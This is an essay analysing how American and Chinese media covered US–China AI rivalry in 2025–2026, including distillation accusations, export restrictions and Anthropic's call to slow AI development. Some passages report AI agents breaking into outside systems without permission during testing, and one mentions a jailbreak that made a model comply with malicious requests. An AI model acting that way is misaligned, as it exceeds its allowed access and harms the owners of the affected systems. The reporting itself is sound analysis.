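CNN's *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026) stayed closest to Kratsios's wording. It also explained that developers widely use distillation and quoted the Chinese embassy's objection to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies. But it stated as background fact that the two countries were "locked in a race", as did AP's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* (2026).

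Semafor's headline, *US accuses China of AI theft*, replaced "foreign entities" with "China". Another news report, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), departed furthest from the memorandum. Opening a false account to question a chatbot breaks the seller's terms, but it is not the same as breaking into the seller's computers. The word "espionage" also suggests that the Chinese state was involved, which the passages of the memorandum quoted by other outlets do not.

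Opinion writers then built on the charge. In July the Washington Examiner op-ed *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* treated the memorandum as proof that the government had "confirmed the pattern" the companies described. The government may have done so, but the companies had been complaining to Washington for months, so its information could have come partly from them.

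In November 2025, an opinion article by CGTN (2025) had already described the copying charge as a "threat narrative" that relied on assertion without evidence. Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026), an English-language commentary of 18 May, cited a DeepSeek paper in *Nature* that explained how the company trained R1. The commentary wrongly dated the paper to September 2024, before R1 existed; *Nature* published it in September 2025.

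The commentary also cited Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer of the paper, to support its claim that DeepSeek had not relied on distilling OpenAI's systems. Tunstall was more careful, telling *Nature* that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek would not have needed to. This is good evidence about R1's reasoning method, but not about what Moonshot or MiniMax did with Claude in later years.

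The same article reported that when researchers asked Anthropic's model in Chinese who it was, it sometimes answered that DeepSeek had developed it. A model can pick up such an answer from web pages that quote another company's chatbot, so these answers are weak evidence of distillation. The same is true when a Chinese model calls itself ChatGPT or Claude.

### Fable 5 goes offline

On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of every user, so it took both models offline everywhere.

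In the *China Daily* op-ed *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, Wang and Zhang (2026) called the order an echo of "Cold War era tactics" and a "both naive and futile" attempt to control software with outdated export rules. Three weeks later, in *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?*, an opinion article in the English edition of *Science and Technology Daily*, Liang and Hu (2026) presented it as an "America First" policy of keeping the best models from the rest of the world. They were more cautious about the facts, writing that the Commerce Department had "reportedly" imposed the controls and that the restriction was temporary.

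These are opinion articles for foreign readers, and their complaint is fair but incomplete. An order that restricts users by nationality also shuts out citizens of America's allies. Such an order fits the threat frame better than the shared-risk frame, because a criminal in the United States could do as much damage with a dangerous model as one abroad. Liang and Hu argued about who had the right to use Mythos 5, contrasting it with Chinese models that are open to people of every nationality. They did not ask whether it was too dangerous for anyone to use freely.

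In their headline, Liang and Hu replied to Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who had called the United States the "superhero" of global AI and China the "supervillain". By the end of the article they had called the United States the supervillain. This is about the closest example in the coverage of what Bronfenbrenner called a mirror image, and it was deliberate. Liang and Hu also quoted Bessent, who had said that the biggest risk in AI was China surpassing America, greater than safety or job losses. They condemned the remark as politics. They ended by asking the two countries to manage AI's security risks together.

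### Kimi K3 and the Shanghai conference

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, just as the year's World AI Conference was starting in Shanghai. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, listed some of the week's headlines:

- "Why Silicon Valley Can't Stop Looking Over Its Shoulder at China" (*New York Times*)
- "Top American AI Execs Sound Alarm on Chinese Models" (*Wall Street Journal*)
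- "China's Top AI Event Delivers Message to the U.S.: We're Coming for You" (*Wall Street Journal*)
- "China's Questionable Tech Strategy" (*The Atlantic*)
- "China's AI models have Trump's AI world at war with itself" (*MIT Technology Review*)

The first three headlines sound alarmed, and the third presents a conference as a threat. But the second attributes the alarm to executives, who sell the products that Chinese models undercut, and in the last two the trouble lies in Beijing's strategy and in Trump's own circle. A think tank chose the list. It includes only the headlines, which editors usually write, and not the articles.

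A later article in *The Atlantic* went much further, judging by the summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's digest of the foreign press, *«Миру следует опасаться китайского превосходства в области ИИ»* ("The world should fear Chinese superiority in AI"). It asked what would happen if China won the race and reported researchers' fears of endless armies of drones and of missile defences that would make America's nuclear arsenal useless. According to the digest, it also said that AI models were already organising cyberattacks and creating new pathogens. These are dangers whoever owns the models, but here they served as reasons to fear a Chinese victory.

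The same digest summarises a *South China Morning Post* report that 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the cooperation organisation Li Qiang proposed in 2025. None of the American headlines on Hoover's list is about the agreement.

On 2 August the English edition of *Global Times* responded with the commentary *Western vilification won’t slow growth of China’s AI* (2026). It accused "some Western media outlets" of attacking cheap Chinese models "in a bid to slow down" China's AI industry, but did not name an outlet or quote an article. It treated Western anxiety as "the best proof" that China was on the right track, and by that reasoning no foreign criticism could count against China. Some of its figures also flatter the Chinese side. For example, it reported that the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese. OpenRouter lets programmers choose among many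 companies' models, so it attracts people looking for a low price, and its rankings leave out the hundreds of millions who use ChatGPT directly.

The Chinese edition ran a longer version of the argument on 23 July in *中国正引领构建AI全球新秩序* ("China is leading the construction of a new global AI order"), an op-ed by a professor of international law (郝, 2026). It began with the American AI sceptic Gary Marcus, who had just written that the United States could not win the race and that Washington should try cooperation and stop treating AI as a zero-sum game, in which one country's gain is the other's loss. The op-ed contrasted this with Bessent's promise, a day later, to search Chinese open models for signs of stolen intellectual property. It then cited American cuts in research funding and Kimi K3's price of about $15 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), two or three times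 cheaper than closed rivals. Although it opened with Marcus's call for cooperation, the op-ed concluded that China would be the "core leading force" in the new order, and it did not mention any danger from AI itself.

Commercial coverage in Chinese was sometimes more cheerful and less political. *“这就是Kimi”!马斯克冲上热搜,两度点赞中国AI公司月之暗面* ("'This is Kimi!' Musk hits the trending list, twice praising the Chinese AI company Moonshot"), a post by 硬核半导 (2026) on the Sina news portal, celebrated Elon Musk's compliments. The post also retold how programmers had found a Chinese model inside a new product from the American company Cursor. It dated the product's release to "today (21st)", though the post went up on 23 July and Cursor had released the product in March. As in the DeepSeek coverage of January 2025, the main news was a rival's approval.

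*US aims to dominate AI but China’s open-source approach is unstoppable* (2026), a *South China Morning Post* editorial, described the same month as a race and welcomed the result. It called Kimi K3 and a new Alibaba model a "one-two punch" and dismissed Bessent's talk of intellectual property theft as "unfounded accusations" from an "old playbook". The editorial disclosed that the paper belongs to Alibaba, which would soon face such accusations itself.

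### Testing both accusations

Bessent had claimed that US officials were "finding watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. A watermark here is a hidden pattern in a model's output that can show where copied text came from. The next day Kratsios said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while evading detection. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), a commentary for the American defence-policy site War on the Rocks, reports both remarks. *America's NIMBY Problem with China*, a commentary by Sobolik, also reports them and quotes Kratsios on a "large-scale, covert" operation. Fable had now appeared in both countries' grievances within six weeks, first as a model that America was keeping from foreigners and then as one that a Chinese company was accused of copying.

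On 6 August, *China Daily* returned the accusation in *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), an editorial subtitled "blame China but distill its models". It discussed a voluntary agreement that the US government was completing with American AI companies. Under the agreement, Chinese open-weight models would not have to pass government safety tests. The editorial interpreted this as giving American companies "considerable freedom to use, fine-tune and distill" the models.

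The editorial names no American company that has distilled a Chinese model. Its only evidence is a rule, which did not create the freedom to do so, since companies that publish open-weight models generally invite others to build on them. The same page also criticises Americans for making unsubstantiated charges against China. It has a good example in a Fox News guest who alleged that Chinese money was behind protests against data centres in Utah and later admitted he had no evidence.

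Other Chinese writers did name companies. In May the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) claimed that American companies were distilling Chinese models too, and gave Cursor as its example. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, advertised its Composer 2 model in March without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer spotted the Chinese model's name in the program's responses, and a Cursor founder admitted that leaving it out had been "a miss".

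Cursor's advertising was careless, but the company did not distil Kimi. It trained Kimi's published parameters further under a commercial licence from a partner company, as The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reported. In Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, Moonshot confirms that it authorised the arrangement and says it is "proud" of it.

Meta provides a better example for the Chinese side. Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) cited unnamed insiders in describing Avocado, a closed model that Meta was developing. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, which relayed the report, said the team was training Avocado with the help of Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. That probably means distillation. On the Chinese commercial site TMTPost,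 Sun (2025) reported the news alongside Mark Zuckerberg's earlier warning that Chinese models might carry state censorship.

| Case | What the company used | Permission | Who attests to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, from Claude | Answers from a closed model | Against the maker's terms | Anthropic; later, US agencies |
| Moonshot, from Fable | Answers from a closed model | Against the maker's terms | The White House |
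| Meta, from Qwen | An open-weight model, in training | Alibaba publishes most Qwen models for reuse | Unnamed insiders |
| Cursor, from Kimi K2.5 | The model's own parameters | Commercial licence | Cursor and Moonshot |

The American accusation is that Chinese companies used deception. The cases behind the Chinese accusation instead suggest hypocrisy, because American companies benefit from Chinese models and the politicians who call those models dangerous seldom mention it. But the documented uses were ones the Chinese developers allowed. The Fudan analysis has a stronger reply in American companies' own treatment of authors. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it had downloaded for training, and Musk asked on X how anyone dared "steal the stuff Anthropic stole".

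The American accusation still needed better evidence than the word of companies that compete with the accused. In September three federal agencies made the accusation in more detail. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. Stan's (2026) news report on The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, led with the list of companies and the American models each had targeted.

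It now looks likely that the companies drew heavily on American models, since American companies can count the requests they receive and the agencies describe the routes in some detail. The claim about "the core" is harder to establish. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens of copied answers would be a tiny part of the total. However, developers use such answers late in training, where a small amount can change a model a great deal. DeepSeek also could not have obtained its most admired engineering, the designs that let its models run cheaply, by questioning a chatbot. A company can invent such designs and still copy a rival's answers, but both the "theft" stories and the "absurd" ones mostly left out this possibility.

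The accusations soon led to threats. The headline of *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026), a news analysis published on the technology site Tom's Hardware on 18 September, included a Chinese warning of "countermeasures" if America tried to constrain Chinese models. In November Cursor told two House committees that it would explore giving up Chinese open-weight models "because of geopolitical risk", according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which drew on a CNBC story. Cursor had a licence for the model it built on, and Moonshot had publicly thanked the company for using it.

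## Who supplies the race story and whether it is accurate

If the United States and China are racing to build the most powerful AI, American newspapers are right to report a race. In 2025 and 2026, researchers, companies and China specialists argued over whether the race story was true, who had been telling it, and what they stood to gain.

The word "race" covers several claims. Hardly anyone disputes that companies in both countries compete for customers and high test scores. Both governments also want their country to lead. The disagreement is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In the strongest version of the race story, both countries are rushing to build AGI, and the first to succeed will gain a lasting advantage over the rest of the world.

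### Companies and officials with a reason to tell it

"When the Chips are Down", a paper finished in April 2026, examines how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China. Its four writers are Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge; the journalists Yi-Ling Liu and Shakeel Hashim; and Coleman Snell. Liu drew on the paper for the article in Transformer, an AI news site that Hashim edits, so the article and the paper are not independent of each other.

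Three of Liu's examples show how American companies have used the race story. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, said that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a state bill on safety testing for powerful models, because it would "let China take the lead on AI".

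Altman wanted money, Zuckerberg wanted lighter rules for his company, and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to stop a bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the arms race as "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them government patronage. Zuckerberg was still making his argument in August 2026, when he wrote in an essay about the need for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

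US officials, as well as companies, have told the race story. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a government body led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. In 2024 another official commission told Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects remarks from both parties, including President Biden's farewell address, in which he said that "America — not China — must lead the world" on AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of the academic and policy literature, attributes the Cold War version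 of the story mainly to state actors and policy pundits.

Liu chose the examples because they fit the pattern and did not count how often companies lobbied without mentioning China, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is. They also don't show that the claims are false, since a claim can be useful to the person making it and still be true.

Anthropic and Nvidia also use the race story to argue for opposite policies. In Entman's terms, they agree on the problem but not the remedy. Anthropic has called for tighter limits on chip sales to China so that America stays ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has called the limits "misguided" and argues that America wins by selling its technology everywhere. Each position suits the company's own business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese model makers and Nvidia would like to supply them.

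Liu's article discloses that *Transformer*'s main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks and formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. It might well welcome an article about companies dodging safety rules. But the article also reflects badly on the foundation, because Liu names it as a backer of two organisations that appear to have shaped Biden's race with China, the research group RAND and Georgetown's CSET. CSET produced the counts of race stories described earlier.

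### Is China racing towards AGI?

In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke disputed in The Wire China that China was racing the US to AGI. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, that its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a vast state project to build it. In their view, American companies were racing one another to AGI, "with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification".

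Liu also points out that the AI+ Initiative, the government's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Liu that the Party has long asked what a technology can do for its goals five years from now. Beijing has also made no concerted move to gather the country's computing power in one place, a step Liu considers necessary for a serious state effort.

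Published plans are weak evidence about secret ones, and the original Manhattan Project was not in any published plan. The lack of a large concentration of chips is better evidence, because a project of that size would be hard to hide. In 2026 Beijing also held back its companies' purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips to favour Chinese suppliers, whereas a government determined to reach AGI first would presumably have taken the best chips it could get.

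Liu acknowledges, however, that the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) counts Alibaba with Meta among the established companies aiming at superintelligence, and cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had called AGI the company's "primary objective". Liu argues that the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests something closer to electricity than to a weapon. Even if that is right, it is hard to leave a company with that objective out of a race to build AGI.

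Liu's other reply is that Chinese companies spend far less. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This compares a start-up with one of the best-funded laboratories in the world. Alibaba, which can fund AI from its other businesses, would be a fairer comparison. The spending gap is large, but it has two possible causes with opposite implications. Chinese companies may doubt, as several prominent Chinese scientists do, that ever more computing power leads to AGI. Or they may lack the chips to try, in which case their lower spending shows that the American controls are working and is little evidence of what they would do without them.

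The evidence on the two governments fits an ongoing rivalry better than a race with a finish line. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping's call to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI and compares it with Biden's aim of keeping America ahead in a contest with no visible end. Werbach sees the Trump administration as the exception because it believes one side can win outright.

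"The Most Dangerous Fiction", a book chapter by Ó hÉigeartaigh, gave critics of the race story their best-known phrase. The fiction is the race for a decisive advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly disputes that China is racing for such an advantage now, and he fears that American behaviour will persuade it to start. But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader keep its lead indefinitely. China's position could change, and in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still wrote cautiously that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

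### Anthropic's case

Anthropic, which has a large stake in the issue, gave the fullest statement of the opposing view in *2028* (2026), published on 14 May. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028, when the company expects "transformative" AI to have arrived. In one, the United States and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead of China and set the rules for the technology. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through much of the world.

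Anthropic treats computing power as the most important ingredient of AI. Citing an analysis of company plans, it says Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese laboratories nevertheless stay close because they have excellent researchers, obtain American chips through smuggling or foreign data centres, and copy American models by distillation. Anthropic argues that if Washington closed those routes, the American lead would grow and then reinforce itself, because AI increasingly helps to build the next AI.

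Anthropic argues that it matters who leads in AI because the need for human enforcers has historically limited authoritarian rule, and powerful AI could remove that limit. It says facial recognition and other surveillance technology already let China repress people in Xinjiang on a scale that human enforcers alone could not manage. The Chinese military is buying commercial AI and has used DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also raises safety concerns, reporting that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The company adds that a close race would tempt laboratories in both countries to release models before testing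 them properly.

This case does not depend on Beijing wanting AGI. Anthropic warns that the word "race" can suggest a finish line and prefers "an ongoing contest for advantage", though it also calls that contest "in large part a race for compute". One of the four fronts Anthropic identifies is how widely each country uses AI, and it cites the AI+ Initiative as evidence that China is competing there. Liu cites the same document as evidence that China is not racing. Both readings are fair because they answer different questions.

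Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and every policy it recommends would hinder its Chinese rivals. Some people without that commercial interest also think the race is real. The historian Ferguson (2026), of the Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers.

Rough estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models support the idea of a close race. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026), Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, who spent decades building technology businesses in China, wrote that the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, but he gave no source for either figure. Anthropic puts the gap at "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain. oiip, an Austrian foreign-policy institute, observed in July 2026 that open models kept catching up with the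 best closed ones within months. Comparisons of publicly available models can also miss the strongest systems, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April only to selected partners.

Graylin and Anthropic draw opposite lessons from the shrinking gap. Graylin concludes that nobody can hold a lead for long, so trying to win once and for all makes no sense. He points out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Anthropic thinks the gap shrank because Chinese companies broke rules that America failed to enforce. Who is right depends partly on how much of Chinese laboratories' progress came from smuggled chips and copied answers. American agencies have alleged copying, but outsiders cannot yet measure it.

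### A sceptic's reply

Two weeks later Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacked the paper in his newsletter, ChinAI. Ding had co-written the 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article on the spread of "AI arms race" headlines. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded and compares the company's certainty to a church's.

The strongest of these objections is about speed. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding's research on earlier general-purpose technologies found that they took decades to change economies and armies, and that electricity changed armies mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a few months in 2028 would matter little. The drawbacks of the chip controls would matter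 more, since the controls give China time and reason to build its own chips.

Ding also doubts that China would use AI better than America if their models were equal. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at about half the American rate, even though China has large cloud companies. The choice between democratic and authoritarian AI also seems false to Ding because the American company Perplexity offers customers a model made by Moonshot, in Beijing.

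Anthropic wrote that it expects transformative AI to *have arrived* by 2028, which fits the earlier forecast of 2026 or 2027 by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ding cites that forecast to accuse the company of quietly moving its deadline, which is unconvincing. In a footnote, Ding also grants "some validity" to the fear that the Chinese state would get early access to a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos, since Chinese law may require companies to report software flaws to the government.

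The strongest objection came from a reader who admired Ding's book but thought the post barely considered that AI might improve very quickly by helping to build itself. Historical averages are a good guide only if AI behaves like electricity, which Anthropic denies. Ding had already argued that automation brings its own delays. When OpenAI had three engineers build a product without writing any code by hand, they spent every Friday for a while cleaning up what the AI had produced. But this was one small team, and the cleanup took only one day a week.

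Newspaper reports of rivalry between US and Chinese companies and governments are well supported. A newspaper that says both countries are racing to AGI is stating as fact something that specialists dispute, at least about the Chinese government. The claim that the winner will take everything is a forecast.

### How the story reaches American readers

Some of the race story is advertising placed in respected publications. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". After China released its 2017 AI plan, the consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS placed a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest with the space race.

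The race story also reaches the news through the people reporters quote. About a week after his advertisement, Wang was the source for *Fortune*'s report of DeepSeek's supposed secret stock of chips. Officials also speak to reporters privately, and in January 2025 two Axios journalists wrote that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". This is unusually direct evidence, because the reporters are describing their own sources. Because of the obstacles to reporting on China that Viola Zhou described, reporters have few people who could contradict these American sources.

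This evidence shows that companies and officials supplied the race story and that reporters had good access to them, but not how much of the coverage came from them. Press releases supplied many of the competition frames that CSET counted, but many of those described ordinary business rivalry. Xie and Jiang classified articles by subject, not by who spoke in them. Reporters could also have used the language of a contest unprompted, since headline writers have long borrowed from sport and war. Finding out would require counting the speakers in a large sample of stories and checking whether the race language comes from them or from the reporter.

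American journalists have also reported on who supplies the race story. The *New Yorker* published the official's remark about Altman's sales pitch, and *Wired* traced the chip controls to a small group of policy advisers who had worked together. As early as 2019, *The Intercept* mocked the comparison with the Cold War and asked, "How would we 'beat' China, exactly?" Such articles appeared alongside the race stories, but a handful of examples can't show how many readers saw them.

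### How the story reaches Chinese readers

The best-documented influence on Chinese coverage is the Party's direction of editors at the main outlets. Direct evidence of instructions about AI is much scarcer. One case is the leaked 2017 order against streaming AlphaGo's match, but it concerned a broadcast. Xinhua's sudden silence about "Made in China 2025" in 2018 looks like another, though Reuters' only evidence of an instruction was the change in the number of mentions. Editors who know what their superiors want may not need an order, and readers cannot tell from the coverage whether editors are obeying the Party or agree with it.

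Chinese media's habit of quoting Americans is easier to see, because the quotes are in the articles themselves. For example, an article of 30 August 2026 by Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, starts with Amodei's vision of a world in which AI cures most diseases. Citing "foreign media", it then reports that Anthropic will tell investors its market could exceed $30 trillion. It contrasts this with American fears about AI and a Chinese ministry's accusation that Anthropic's coding tool secretly sent users' data abroad. The article asks how a company convinced it was saving humanity became a byword for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony".

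Anthropic's May paper had accused the Chinese Communist Party of using AI for surveillance, and the Chinese article made the same accusation against Anthropic. Here the two sides do mirror each other in Bronfenbrenner's sense, except that one accused a government and the other a company. The article also relied on American sources to show both the company's power and the public's dislike of it. *Global Times* had likewise cited Tyler Cowen, Gary Marcus and Eric Schmidt against Washington. Chinese readers find American critics of US policy more persuasive than an editor in Beijing, and an editor can quote those critics accurately while leaving out the replies to them.

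Anthropic used the same method in the other direction, citing an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet to support its charge that Chinese laboratories rely on copying. The article called distillation the "back door" on which they depend. Four days after Anthropic's paper appeared, the English edition of *Science and Technology Daily*, also state-run, called the American accusation absurd. Evidently, state media either were not all following one instruction or had a different one for foreign readers.

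These cases show that Chinese editors quote Americans to Chinese readers, but not how often. Reporters normally quote people from the countries they cover, and American articles about China quote Chinese scientists and officials too. A better test would be whether party-state outlets quote American critics of the US government more often than its defenders, and by how much.

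## September to December 2026: coverage of the calls to slow AI down

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) got into outside systems without permission while American companies were testing them. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly.

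The danger in this story came from agents built by American companies, not from China, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with Amodei. It was therefore a good test of whether the American and Chinese press could cover AI as a common problem, though an imperfect one, because Amodei brought the rivalry into the essay himself. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times news report of 14 September, reports 12 mentions of China in the essay.

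Amodei proposed that companies admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, that the leading laboratories in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek an international arrangement that included China. But he did not trust China to keep to it. The Taiwanese daily United Daily News summarised him as warning that if democracies held back and China did not, AI could become strong enough to give China geopolitical dominance. He therefore also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*) and to act against smuggling, copying and the theft of models. He expected these measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

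### How much room the danger got

Reuters reported the essay on 13 September together with President Trump's response. *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026), the version printed in the South African newspaper Business Day, covered Trump in its headline and first three paragraphs. He told reporters in Ireland that America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". The next eleven paragraphs covered Amodei's plan and the reasons for it. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Anthropic had disclosed another case of a model hacking outside systems, and Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

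Trump's argument about China took up only the second paragraph, and the danger of AI got far more space. But readers who stopped after that paragraph learned that Trump thought the warnings were exaggerated and wanted to beat China, without learning what the warnings were.

A follow-up story from the agency, which the Indian broadcaster NDTV ran as *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, had a different emphasis. One of its nine paragraphs mentioned the fear of human extinction that two Anthropic researchers had voiced. Most of the others covered Global Times' attack on Amodei, Amodei's demands for chip limits and Trump's remark about winning. The story ended with the news that the two governments planned to discuss the safety of advanced AI that month.

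Two stories from one agency are weak evidence about American coverage as a whole, and the newspapers that reprinted them may have written the headlines. Some American reports focused more on money. The Associated Press noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and *The Atlantic* predicted that some people would dismiss the essay as "po-faced posturing" by an executive who stood to gain from making his product sound unprecedented. The Global Times news report, which collected Western doubts about Amodei, included both remarks.

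American officials made different arguments about the lead over China. Trump called fears that AI could take over the world a "hoax", according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, and the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy", according to Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accepted that laboratories should answer for what they build, but Paraguay's ABC Color reported his warning that nothing else would matter if Beijing pulled ahead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that companies could regulate themselves.

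David Sacks had used similar reasoning against Biden's safety-testing order in January 2025, but he was reacting to a Chinese company's success. In September 2026, officials used the argument to answer a warning from American companies about American systems.

The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) said Anthropic's Dario Amodei must be the most annoying chief executive in the country. Its headline told him to "shut up and dribble", a phrase a Fox News host used in 2018 to tell the basketball player LeBron James to stay out of politics. On the British site UnHerd, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) endorsed Trump's slogan about winning. Three days earlier, Global Times had denounced the same plan as an attack on China. Amodei had asked for both a slower American industry and a weaker Chinese one, and each critic objected to the part that would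 hurt their own side.

Karpf (2026) criticized the plan on other grounds in the American policy magazine Tech Policy Press, asking in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf was worried about the race between companies for market share and investors' money, a race that Anthropic was winning.

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto compared the dispute to the one between Oppenheimer and Truman over the atomic bomb, describing the industry as afraid and both governments as unafraid. Alberto also wrote that Xi Jinping had called the plan a "Cold War playbook", but the phrase came from the tabloid Global Times. Errors like this make the two governments look further apart than their own statements do.

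### Three Chinese texts

Global Times replied to Amodei's essay on 13 September, a day after it appeared, under a headline accusing America's "tech right" of producing a Cold War script aimed at Chinese AI. Reuters called the reply an editorial. It first compared Amodei's appeal to a campaign against *neijuan*, a popular Chinese word for exhausting competition that benefits nobody, then claimed that the essay concealed many clauses meant to contain China. ABC Color's Spanish-language report called this a "hidden agenda".

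The agenda was fairly open, since Amodei had listed the measures in plain words. The next day, Hu Xijin (2026), the former editor of Global Times, described it as both open and strong in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* ("Amodei wants to make the AI slowdown a cage for China's AI development").

In its editorial, the Global Times used the danger of losing control over AI, which both countries face, as a reason not to restrict Chinese companies. It first described this danger as a problem for all humanity, which is the shared-risk frame. At the end it argued that cutting China out would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control" and defeat the purpose of slowing down. It did not explain how a ban on chip sales would make AI harder to control. It also accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from AI governance, after acknowledging that he wanted to negotiate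 a joint slowdown with China once America was further ahead.

On 16 September, People's Daily published a more authoritative text, a page-three commentary under Zhong Sheng, its pen name for official positions on foreign affairs. The commentary answered the three American agencies that had accused Chinese companies of copying models by distillation, and did not mention Amodei. People's Daily called the accusation "double standards", saying that American companies' own research reports showed them distilling Chinese models on a large scale, though it named no company.

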